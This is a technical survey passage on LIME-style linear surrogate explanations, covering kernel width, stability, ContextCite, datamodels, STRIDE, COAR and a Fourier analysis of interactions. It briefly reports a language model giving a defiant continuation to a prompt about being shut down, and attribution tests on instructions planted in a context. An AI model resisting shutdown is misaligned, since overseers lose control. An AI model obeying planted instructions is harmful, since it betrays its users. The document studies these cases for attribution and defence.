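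The limiting weights are linear in the explained model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its weights are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees, apart from sampling noise.

This makes it possible to work out explanations by hand. Take a model that returns 1 when p given words are all present and 0 otherwise. For a wide kernel and a long text, all p words survive in about 1/(p + 1) of the masks, and Mardaoui and Garreau's approximations give each of the words a weight near

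6·(1/(p + 1) − 1/(p + 2)) = 6/((p + 1)(p + 2))

All other words get weights near zero. A single word gets 1, two words get 0.5 each, and three words get 0.3 each. (These values depend on how often the masks keep each word, so another way of drawing masks would change some of them.)

One of their test models returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Written with masks, the model is m1 + m2·m3 − m1·m2·m3. Adding up the contributions of the three terms gives "food" a weight of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The ranking is right, but a reader would not learn from these weights that "about" has no effect unless "everything" is also there.

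Mardaoui and Garreau also analyse linear models built on TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text and rare in others. For these models, LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its score. The factor exceeds 1 because each text's vector of scores is rescaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest.

The kernel width can matter for text too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at widths around 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. A reader would therefore conclude that the word raised the prediction at the default width of 0.25, but lowered it at a width of around 0.1. For the small "food" model, changing the width from 0.05 to 0.35 shifted the weights only slightly and did not change their order. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose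 the width.

### Is every model nearly linear close by?

A common defence of local surrogates is that even a complicated model is approximately linear close enough to a given point. This is true for smooth functions of continuous inputs, where halving the distance from the point cuts the error of the tangent line to about a quarter.

Masks don't allow this kind of zooming, because the smallest possible change removes a whole word. In "Her acting never fails to impress", removing just "never" flips the classifier's prediction.

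With unlimited samples and no penalty, narrowing the kernel eventually leaves weight only on the original and the masks that remove a single input. With d inputs, these give d + 1 outputs, and the surrogate has d + 1 unknowns, so it fits them all exactly. Each input's weight in the surrogate is then the drop in output when that input alone is removed. In the earlier example of two sentences that are both required, the output is 4 with both sentences and 0 otherwise, so each sentence gets a weight of 4 instead of 2. With both removed, this surrogate predicts −4, but the true output is 0.

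Every model is linear in a small enough neighbourhood of masks, because every function is. A perfect linear fit there therefore gives no information about how the inputs interact.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be highly non-linear even close to the prediction, in which case no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest measuring the linear fit on the sampled masks and reporting it to the user.

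Narrowing the kernel also wastes samples. For text, the package multiplies the exponent by ½ and uses cosine distance, which gives these weights:

| Share of words removed | Width 0.25 (default) | Width 0.10 | Width 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.014 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 0.024 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At the default width, the fit is not very local, because a text with half its words missing still gets half the weight of the original. At width 0.05 the fit is local, but only about one mask in seven has a weight above a third. In a text of 29 distinct words, those are the masks that remove four words or fewer.

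The waste is much worse for images, where each patch is kept or removed with equal probability. Tan and colleagues consider an image with 20 patches, using Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 0.25. A mask that removes half the patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that removes a single patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The chance of drawing a mask that removes at most one patch is about 2 in 100,000, so nearly every sample has a negligible weight. The ridge penalty, which was negligible in the text case, now dominates and pulls all the surrogate's coefficients towards zero.

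That calculation may not describe what most users get. The Python documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images. With the kernel formula used for text, a mask that removes half the patches would then have a weight of about 0.5. A width of 0.25 can therefore give almost no locality or extreme locality, depending on the distance measure. For image LIME without a penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) also proves that the surrogate's weights converge, with a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with exp(4/σ²).

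### Different lists from different runs

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can select different inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early study of this uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated it with a forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, each time drawing 1,000 samples and selecting five inputs with the LASSO. Only three inputs appeared in every list, and their order changed between runs.

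Their repair, S-LIME, keeps the LASSO path and adds a test at every step. When least-angle regression is about to add an input, S-LIME compares the two candidates most correlated with the residual. If c1 and c2 are their current correlations, it accepts the leader only if

c1 − c2 > z·√(2v/n)

where n is the number of samples, v is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and z sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 is there because both the present run and a repeat of it would be noisy. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would settle the matter, draws them, and starts again. A gap of one unit of √(2v/n) calls for 1.645² ≈ 2.7 times as many samples.

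If two inputs had equal effects, this would never stop, so the user has to set a maximum. The two floor-area columns in the earlier example would probably reach it.

Zhou and colleagues measure stability with the Jaccard index, the number of inputs that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. On the tumour data, the average index for lists of five was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. A harder test used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements over 24 hours). For two patients, LIME's lists of five had indices of 0.26 and 0.18, and S-LIME's had 1.0 and 0.78. Much of the improvement presumably comes from extra samples, since LIME had 1,000 in this comparison and S-LIME could draw up to 100,000. S-LIME adds a way of telling how many samples are needed.

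(A 2022 method with almost the same name, s-LIME, addresses a different problem, the breakdown of the surrogate when the kernel is very narrow.)

GLIME, from Tan and colleagues, moves LIME's distance weights from the regression into the sampling, so it draws masks close to the original and counts them all equally. It keeps LIME's ridge penalty, though its general formula also allows an L1 penalty. The version closest to LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and converges to the same coefficients as LIME.

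On 100 ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 patches from runs with different random seeds. At width 0.25, the Jaccard index between LIME's lists was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 patches. GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. Removing the distance weights also made LIME more stable at narrow widths.

I would not read too much into stability at that width, and the formula shows why.

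At σ = 0.25 the probability of keeping a patch is 0.9999999, so 400 masks of a 40-patch image would almost certainly all leave the image unchanged, and every run would agree because the samples were identical. At σ = 0.5 the probability is 0.98, and a mask removes a little under one patch on average, which makes the test more meaningful.

Another version of GLIME adds small random noise to the image instead of removing patches. The noise can be as small as one likes, so the argument about zooming in does apply. But the weights now describe how the output responds to slight changes in the image, which may be quite different from how it responds when a patch is missing.

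Stability also doesn't show that the weights are right. In the floor-area example, more samples would only make LIME return −0.27 more consistently. Zhou and colleagues similarly caution that in their own sepsis test, a linear model with a few inputs may not suit a recurrent network at all.

### Fitting on real rows

BELLA, by Radulovic and colleagues, fits surrogates to real rows and the model's predictions for them, without querying the model again. It sorts the rows by distance from the one being explained, then fits surrogates to increasingly large groups of the nearest rows, up to the whole table. It keeps the neighbourhood with the best lower confidence limit on the fit, which favours large neighbourhoods as well as those where the surrogate fits well.

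BELLA still uses an L1 penalty, but only to select columns. Using five-fold cross-validation, it picks the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, which selects fewer columns. The folds are fixed slices of the table, so repeated runs give identical results.

In one example, a neural network predicts that a telephone customer is worth $551 to the company. BELLA's surrogate predicts $557 using four columns, including the customer's age and total calling time. The same equation covers 476 other customers. Across 12 datasets, BELLA's surrogates covered 49.5% of the training rows on average, compared with 3.8% for LIME's. BELLA's normalised error was about half of LIME's for explanations of the same length. On a dataset about wind, BELLA chose the entire table as the neighbourhood, so its surrogate was global.

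BELLA never changes an input to test the effect on the prediction, so it can't distinguish the features a model uses from features that are merely correlated with them in the data. It would work equally well on recorded house prices, with no model involved. Radulovic and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for describing data. But when BELLA is used to explain a model, its surrogate shows how predictions vary across real cases without testing how changing a single feature would affect them.

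### Explaining a model that returns only text

LIME needs a number for every mask, but some commercial language models return only text. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, query the commercial model once to get an answer. They give the masked prompts to a smaller open model and measure how much each mask changes the probability that this model assigns to the answer. They measure the distance between each masked prompt and the original using rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), a way of encoding word positions. The kernel width is the median of these distances, so at least half of the masks have a weight of 0.37 or more.

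RoPE-LIME has no L1 penalty. It fits its weights by weighted least squares, so every sentence gets a weight. The "Sparse-K" in its description refers to how it draws masks. Picov and Goru describe the number of masks as growing with the logarithm of the number of sentences. But in their best settings for four or more sentences, they multiply that logarithm by the number of sentences, so the mask count grows slightly faster than the sentence count.

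They tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sentences and wrong ones. With 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME scored 0.46 and removing one sentence at a time scored 0.27. With two or three sentences, the scores were 0.93 and 0.85. Picov and Goru chose the best settings for each length using the same questions they report results on, which somewhat inflates the method's scores. The annotations record which sentences a person would need for the answer. The small model may have relied on different sentences, and the commercial model, whose answer is being explained, may have differed from both.

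## Surrogates for context, training data and model components

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used on the Antarctic answer, is roughly LIME without the distance weights. It fits a LASSO to random masks that keep or drop each part of the context with equal probability. Colleagues at MIT had already applied similar methods to training examples and to the filters inside a network. Masking a context takes one run of a language model, whereas masking training data means training a new model, which takes far more computation. The computation per mask limits the number of masks, which largely determines what a reader can conclude from a zero weight.

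### Sentences in a context

Dropping the distance weights helped ContextCite find the sentences that most affected an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with Kernel SHAP, a variant of LIME that gives most weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Both methods used the LASSO. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when there were few masks.

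They also tested whether sparsity helps. They had Llama-3-8B summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, then explained each sentence of each response separately. On masks not used for fitting, the LASSO was accurate after only a few queries, while ordinary least squares needed more queries for the same accuracy. When there are fewer masks than source sentences, standard least-squares software returns the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the credit over nearly all the source sentences.

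The count of relevant sentences may be somewhat too low, because it includes only sentences whose removal alone changes a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. If two sentences state the same fact, neither may pass that test.

The main benchmark used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote the responses. ContextCite competed with four other ways of scoring sentences:

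- the drop in log-probability when that sentence alone is missing (leave-one-out)
- the attention the model pays to the sentence
- the size of the gradient at the sentence's words
- the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the statement

The first metric was the drop in the statement's log-probability after deleting the one, three or five top-ranked sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods, and more masks could improve it further. Attention performed almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. By construction, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is deleted, but leave-one-out needs a query for every sentence, and a TyDi QA article has 166 on average.

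Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with single words as the inputs on the reading-comprehension dataset DROP. It still matched or beat the other methods, but it predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately than with sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### The linear datamodeling score

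Their measure of those predictions was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced for training data. It works for any method that gives each input a score. Draw t new random masks m⁽¹⁾, …, m⁽ᵗ⁾ and record the outputs. For each mask, add up the scores of the inputs it keeps:

s(m) = b1·m1 + b2·m2 + … + bd·md

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between f(m⁽¹⁾), …, f(m⁽ᵗ⁾) and s(m⁽¹⁾), …, s(m⁽ᵗ⁾). It is 1 if the sums rank the masks in the same order as the true outputs and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Researchers average it over many predictions.

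The LDS is less strict than R² because it depends only on the order of the outputs. Suppose two inputs multiply the output by 10 and by 100, so the four masks give outputs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best linear surrogate ranks these outputs correctly, so its LDS is 1, but its R² is 0.72. The two inputs interact strongly on this scale, which lowers the R² but not the LDS.

The test masks also usually come from the same distribution as the masks used for fitting. When these masks delete about half the text, the test favours surrogates like ContextCite over leave-one-out, whose scores measure the effect of removing one part from the full text. ContextCite's results on deleting the top few sentences are therefore more persuasive than its LDS.

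### Zero weights in a context

With 98 sentences and 32 masks, a sentence gets a dependable weight only if restoring it moves the logit by at least about one standard deviation of the noise. With 256 masks, the threshold falls to about 0.4 standard deviations. A zero weight from 32 masks is therefore much stronger evidence against a dominant effect than against a modest one.

A non-zero weight can also be due to chance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fix λ at 0.01 instead of cross-validating it. With many masks, that penalty would remove only sentences that shift the logit by a few hundredths. With 32 masks, chance correlations will usually be far larger than 0.01, so irrelevant sentences can be selected with small weights. It makes more sense to interpret the few largest weights than the whole selected set.

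Some weights are zero for reasons unrelated to noise. If many sentences repeat a fact, deleting any one of them rarely changes the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe another case, where a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement may get no sources, because the query leaves the first in place and the model can work out the age from it. The birth date in the context still affected the second statement, but only through the first.

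The weights also describe effects on the probability of a whole statement. In tests with instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one of the exceptions, the planted sentence told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a pool player. Most of the answer came from the genuine article, so genuine sentences outranked the planted one. Someone checking for tampering would do better to explain the suspicious phrase alone than the full answer.

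### Models that return only text

When a commercial model returns only text, RoPE-LIME uses probabilities from a smaller open model. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) test a more direct method as a baseline for their own. They delete random sentences from the prompt, have the model generate a new answer, and measure how similar that answer is to the sentence they want to explain. Then they fit a distance-weighted LASSO, choosing λ by five-fold cross-validation.

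Their own method needs no such queries to explain an answer, although training it requires 20,000 answers from the model under study. They first train an energy-based model, a network that assigns low scores ("energies") to prompts and answers that belong together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that fit a given answer sentence, with an L1 penalty to keep the selection small.

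Rezaee and colleagues compared the methods on short biographies that two open models wrote from lists of facts, using only the models' text. They measured how strongly a new answer implied the original sentence when the model received only the selected facts, then subtracted the same measure for prompts without those facts. A larger difference is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
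| Cross-validated LASSO | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The baseline did slightly better, so the argument for the energy-based method is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. The LASSO used 1,000 queries per prompt, which puts the break-even point at 20 prompts. But these prompts have only about 15 sentences, and with ContextCite's 32 queries the break-even point would be 625 prompts. 32 queries may be too few here, because freshly written answers vary more than probabilities do, but Rezaee and colleagues don't report how few would be enough.

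With 1,000 masks for 15 sentences, a zero weight is fairly good evidence that a sentence has little average effect on the similarity score. But the score may miss important differences between answers. An answer with one wrong digit in a birth year is still very similar to the original, so the sentence that supplies the year could get almost no weight.

### Training examples

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) use training examples as the surrogate's inputs, instead of the text in a model's context. To explain one test image, they train a network from scratch on a random subset of the training set and record its margin on that image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They repeat this with many subsets and fit a LASSO surrogate, called a datamodel.

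A datamodel explains the training procedure, since no network appears in the data more than once. Training is random, so two networks trained on the same subset give different margins, and the datamodel describes the average margin across such networks.

CIFAR-10, the main dataset in the datamodels paper, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so a datamodel has 50,000 weights. Each query requires training a network, and sparsity makes the number of queries feasible. Ordinary least squares would need more than 50,000 trained networks just to determine the weights, but if only 100 images mattered, Wainwright's formula would give about 2,300.

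In practice Ilyas and colleagues trained far more networks, because one photograph's effect is tiny compared with the randomness of training. They used a small, heavily optimised network that trains in 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 a day. At that rate, the 300,000 networks they trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 would take over a week. Every network can be tested on every image, so they used the same networks for all 10,000 test images and, with a small change to the regression, all 50,000 training images. Standard LASSO software ran out of memory or never finished, so they had to write their own.

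The penalty is useful even with 300,000 networks for 50,000 weights. Least squares without a penalty had a higher error on new subsets than the LASSO did with only 10,000 networks. Part of the reason is that noise in the least-squares weights increases the prediction error. With n queries and d inputs, the increase is approximately d/(n − d) times the noise variance. Here that is 50,000/250,000, or a fifth of the noise variance, and the effects to be estimated are small.

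Across test images and new random subsets, the datamodels' predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins (averaged over 100 networks per subset). Pooling the images raises this correlation, because easy images have high margins whatever the subset. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three images separately and found that the linear relation held within each.

A harder test removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. Some groups were the images with the largest weights, and others were selected by rival methods. Predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs. The groups selected by rival methods presumably included many images with zero weight, so the result is also some evidence that such images don't have large effects.

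For about half of 300 test images, deleting about 250 or fewer of the training images with the largest weights was enough to make newly trained networks misclassify the test image. For a fifth of the test images, deleting fewer than 40 was enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed over 90% of the estimates of how many deletions were needed.

Whether the surrogate gives a training example zero weight depends on how much of the training set each network sees. Suppose the training set contains five nearly identical photographs of an aeroplane, and any one of them is enough for a network to classify a test image correctly. Adding one helps only if the other four are missing. The last column gives the chance that all four are missing, assuming each photograph is drawn independently.

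| Share of CIFAR-10 kept | Networks trained | Average accuracy | Other four all missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | 66% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 6% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 0.4% |

When each subset contains 75% of the training data, each photograph's average effect is 0.4% of the group's full effect, and the LASSO would probably set all five weights to zero. At 10%, each photograph's average effect is about two thirds of the full effect. Ilyas and colleagues observed this with one test image, where the datamodel fitted at 10% identified a set of near-duplicates that the one fitted at 50% missed. But when a prediction depends on just a few unusual images, small subsets nearly always leave them out, and the datamodel may spread their effect over a larger group. Datamodels fitted on larger subsets also had fewer non-zero weights.

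A zero weight therefore supports only the conclusion that, at this subset size, adding the image changes the average margin too little for this many networks to detect. With 300,000 networks, the detection limit is small, around 2% of the noise's standard deviation. But someone who wants to delete all the zero-weight images, or tell a photographer that their picture had no influence, should check other subset sizes first. The surrogate also can't show how the image affected a particular trained network.

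### Replacing the retraining

Park and colleagues treat datamodels as a kind of oracle for the LDS, accurate but often requiring too much computation to use. Their method, TRAK, estimates influence from the gradients of a few trained models, without the LASSO. On CIFAR-10, it can match datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the LASSO but avoid retraining the model. They divide a language model's training data into as many as 1,000 subsets, with each example in several of them. For each subset, they learn a steering operator, a small add-on that reads the frozen model's internal activations and shifts its output logits. They train each operator to improve predictions on its subset and leave other predictions unchanged. To explain a new text, they apply the operators one at a time and record how much each lowers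 the model's error on that text. The LASSO then divides these changes among the individual training examples.

Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment uses 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million examples. They justify this with a theorem from compressive sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If k examples matter out of n, the number of measurements required grows as k·log(n/k), which is 617 for k = 50. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this figure. Wainwright's formula, which has an exact constant but assumes a different kind of table, would give about 1,700.

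STRIDE was tested on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, all trained for the study. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was between 0.158 and 0.179. AirRep, the strongest competing method, scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. It was too slow for the largest, which would have taken it an estimated 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. In tests of fine-tuning on four instruction datasets, STRIDE scored highest on two and AirRep on the other two.

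These are the best scores in the pre-training comparison, but they are low. A rank correlation of 0.17 means the predicted order accounts for about 3% of the variance in the true order. Some of the remaining variance comes from randomness in training, which no method could predict.

STRIDE's measurements also give little evidence about whether training examples have additive effects, because the operators' training objective includes a penalty on responses that a sum over examples can't reproduce. The LASSO then fits well partly because Dagli and colleagues built the operators to suit it. They acknowledge that additivity may fail, for instance when a model memorises examples.

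A zero weight is least informative when the inputs are training examples. The LASSO can't select more inputs than it has measurements, so at least 11.399 million of the 11.4 million examples must get zero, whatever their influence. A non-zero weight suggests an influence that still has to be tested. When Dagli and colleagues gave the model OLMo-2-7B a prompt about humans trying to shut it down, its continuation was defiant, and the example STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors about government shutdowns. The shared word makes the link plausible, but testing whether that text mattered would require retraining the model without it.

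### Components of a model

A surrogate's inputs can also be parts of the explained model, which requires access to the model's weights. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) set the weights of random sets of components in a trained image classifier to zero and record the margin on one image. Their method, COAR, fits a linear surrogate to the results. They define the regression as ordinary least squares with no L1 penalty, so the surrogate isn't sparse.

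They don't need sparsity because the network is already trained, so each query only requires running it again on an image. Every experiment used more queries than components. The last column below gives the d/(n − d) approximation from the datamodel example, as a share of the variance that the surrogate can't explain.

| Model | Components | Switched off per query | Queries | Added error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
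| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 | 71% |

By this estimate, noise in the surrogate's weights makes it considerably less accurate for the largest model. An L1 penalty might help if few rows matter to any one image. In all three models, COAR's predictions for new sets of switched-off components still correlated better with the true margins than those of four rival methods, including when the test switched off a different share of components than the fitting had. Shah and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect a sum of separate effects to work so well in networks whose components interact heavily.

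They then edited models by switching off components chosen by weight. This could correct individual errors, make a classifier "forget" one class, or reduce errors caused by words written on objects. These edits show that the weights can guide useful changes, but they provide less evidence about the components with weights near zero.

Least squares gives almost every component a non-zero weight, so it doesn't select a subset of them. Calling a component irrelevant therefore requires choosing a threshold, and for the largest model many small weights may be mostly noise. A small weight also applies to only one image, so a filter that responds to wheels may have a small weight for a picture of a cat and still be essential for recognising lorries.

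The surrogate's weights also depend on how components are switched off. Shah and colleagues stress that setting a component's parameters to zero doesn't remove it, because later layers still receive a signal, often one unlike any they received in training. A filter that always produces the same value carries no information about the image, but zeroing it could disrupt later layers and so give it a large weight in the surrogate. A filter whose output on this image is already close to zero will get a small weight, even if a different output would have changed the prediction.

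## What a linear fit captures and what interactions leave out

When random masks keep or drop each input independently, we can calculate exactly how much of a model's behaviour a linear surrogate can reproduce. To do this, we write the masked output f(m) as a sum with one term for every possible group of inputs. The surrogate can match the terms for single inputs, but not the terms for groups of two or more.

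### One term for every group

Suppose a biased coin decides the fate of each input, keeping it with probability p. ContextCite uses p = 0.5, and Shah and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.95 for the components of image classifiers. (LIME's text masks don't fit this description, because their columns are correlated.) Centre and scale each entry of the mask:

z_i = (m_i − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Each z_i has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 0.5, z_i is 1 if the input is kept and −1 if it is removed. At p = 0.9, removals are rare, so the values are 0.33 and −3.

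For a group T of inputs, let z_T be the product of the z values of its members, so the group of inputs 1 and 3 has the term z_1·z_3. The empty group has the constant term 1. Any function of the masks can then be written as

f(m) = c_0 + Σ c_i·z_i + Σ c_ij·z_i·z_j + (terms for groups of three or more)

This works for any f because there are as many groups as masks, 2^d of each. The Fourier coefficient c_T of the group T is the average of f(m)·z_T over the random masks.

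The product terms are uncorrelated with each other. Take two different groups, and suppose input 3 belongs to only one of them. Because the inputs are independent, the average of the product of the two terms splits into factors, one of which is the average of z_3. That average is zero, so the whole product is zero. The variance of f therefore splits into separate contributions from each group:

variance of f = sum of c_T² over all groups except the empty one

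The "both required" example from the start, where the output is 4 if both sentences are present and 0 otherwise, shows how this works. At p = 0.5, m_1 equals (1 + z_1)/2, so

f = 4·m_1·m_2 = (1 + z_1)(1 + z_2) = 1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1·z_2

All four coefficients are 1. The variance is 3, of which each sentence contributes 1 and their interaction contributes 1.

### What the best linear surrogate keeps

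A linear surrogate in the same notation is g = a_0 + Σ a_i·z_i. Its average squared error over the random masks is

(c_0 − a_0)² + Σ (c_i − a_i)² + (sum of c_T² over groups of two or more)

There are no cross terms, because the product terms are uncorrelated. The first two parts vanish if each a equals the matching c. The third part contains none of the surrogate's weights, so no choice of weights can change it. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved this for surrogates whose inputs are training examples, but nothing in the argument depends on what the inputs are. The best linear surrogate has

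R² = (sum of c_i² over single inputs) / (sum of c_T² over all non-empty groups)

For the two sentences this is 2/3, and the average squared error is 1, as in the table of four masks earlier.

When inputs are coded as ones and zeros, the weight of input i is b_i = c_i/√(p(1 − p)). Saunshi and colleagues show that this weight equals the average change in output when input i is added, so the best linear weights are exactly the main effects. Ilyas and colleagues had already suggested reading a datamodel's weights this way, but proved it only for p = 0.5 with a ridge penalty.

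With an L1 penalty, the problem still splits into a separate problem for each input, and the LASSO soft-thresholds each c_i by λ. The penalty adds λ² to the squared error for every input it keeps and c_i² for every input it drops, so the LASSO never does better on average than the unpenalised surrogate. Saunshi and colleagues apply the penalty to weights on unscaled 0/1 inputs, which makes the threshold proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The same λ therefore gives a threshold 1.67 times as high at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

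More queries bring each a_i closer to c_i, but the third part of the error remains. This explains why LASSO surrogates in *ProxySPEX* stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Those experiments used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for a text with n inputs, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word film review. That is far more than should be needed to fit a weighted sum of 300 terms if it described the model well.

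The same result appeared earlier in the theory of cooperative games, where the inputs are players and a mask is a coalition. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace it to Hammer and Holzman, who in 1992 found the best linear approximation when all coalitions count equally. Marichal and Mathonet let each player have a different probability of joining. They show that if the average output is written as a function of these probabilities, p_1, …, p_d, the weight of input i is the rate at which the average changes as p_i rises. For f = m_1·m_2 the average is p_1·p_2, so input 1 has weight p_2. This is the probability that input 2 is present, which is the only case in which input 1 matters.

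Another of their formulas gives R² for a surrogate that may include larger groups of inputs, as the sum of the squared correlations between the output and each product term in the surrogate. Adding the pairs raises R² by their share of the variance and leaves the single-input coefficients c_i unchanged. This holds only for centred terms. With plain ones and zeros, the linear surrogate for 4·m_1·m_2 gives both inputs a weight of 2, but adding the product m_1·m_2 to the surrogate reduces both weights to zero. Comparing the weights of surrogates with and without interaction terms therefore requires knowing whether the terms are centred.

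### Worked examples at p = 0.5

Suppose the output is 1 when all k inputs in a group are present and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, each m_i is (1 + z_i)/2, so f is the product of k such factors. Multiplying out gives 2^k terms, one per group, and every coefficient is 1/2^k. Only k of the 2^k − 1 non-constant terms belong to single inputs, so

R² = k/(2^k − 1)

Suppose a model gives an answer only when all n of the sentences it needs are present, and each sentence is included independently with probability 1/2. The best linear fit then explains n/(2^n − 1) of the variance in whether the answer appears. This share is 0.67 for two sentences, 0.43 for three, 0.16 for five and under 0.01 for ten. A linear surrogate therefore describes an answer that needs two sentences tolerably, but one that needs five very poorly.

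Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present. At p = 0.5,

f = 1/2 − (1/2)·z_1·z_2

Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations of the inputs are equally common. Adding input 1 raises the output by 1 when input 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 when input 2 is present, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of input 2. A linear fit therefore has an R² of 0, although the two inputs completely determine the output.

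Majority voting fits better. With three inputs, and with the output written as 1 if at least two are present and −1 otherwise,

f = (1/2)(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) − (1/2)·z_1·z_2·z_3

The four squared coefficients are each 1/4, and three of them belong to single inputs, so the linear surrogate has an R² of 0.75. The pairs contribute nothing, so adding all of them to the surrogate would leave R² at 0.75.

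For any odd number of inputs d, one input changes the outcome of the vote only if the others split evenly. Its coefficient is the probability t of that tie, and R² is d·t². With five inputs, t is 6/16 and R² is 0.70. With nine, R² is 0.67. For large d, t is close to √(2/(πd)), so R² approaches 2/π, or about 0.64. O'Donnell (2021) covers these coefficients in a textbook chapter on majority and threshold functions.

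The contrast with "all present" is surprising, because both functions compare the number of inputs present with a threshold. Majority has its threshold in the middle, with half of the masks on each side, while "all present" has its threshold at the far end, far from most masks. Adding an input therefore has a large effect on "all present" in the rare masks that contain all the others, and no effect in the rest. More generally, any function that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and passes it for exactly half of the coin-toss masks, has a linear R² of at least 0.5.

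Fitted language models contain such terms too. For the review line "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues show a surrogate with four single-word terms, two pairs and a triple. Ignoring signs, the coefficients are:

| Group | Size of coefficient | Square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| fails | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| to | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| impress | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| never, fails | 0.70 | 0.49 |
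| never, impress | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| never, fails, impress | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The largest of the seven terms is a three-word interaction, and the single-word terms account for 0.71 of the total of 2.42. If these seven terms were the whole function, the best linear surrogate would therefore have an R² of 0.29.

### The same model under different masks

The coefficients depend on p, so R² describes the masks as well as the model. For "all k present", the general formula is

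R² = k·p^(k−1)·(1 − p)/(1 − p^k)

At p = 0.9, two inputs give 0.95 instead of 0.67. The table applies the same calculation to other functions. Its last column gives the weight of each input when the output is 0 or 1.

| Output is 1 when | R² at p = 0.1 | R² at p = 0.5 | R² at p = 0.9 | Weight of each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both of two are present | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | p |
| all three are present | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.90 | p² |
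| all five are present | below 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.80 | p⁴ |
| at least one of two is present | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1 − p |
| exactly one of two is present | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 1 − 2p |
| at least two of three are present | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 2p(1 − p) |

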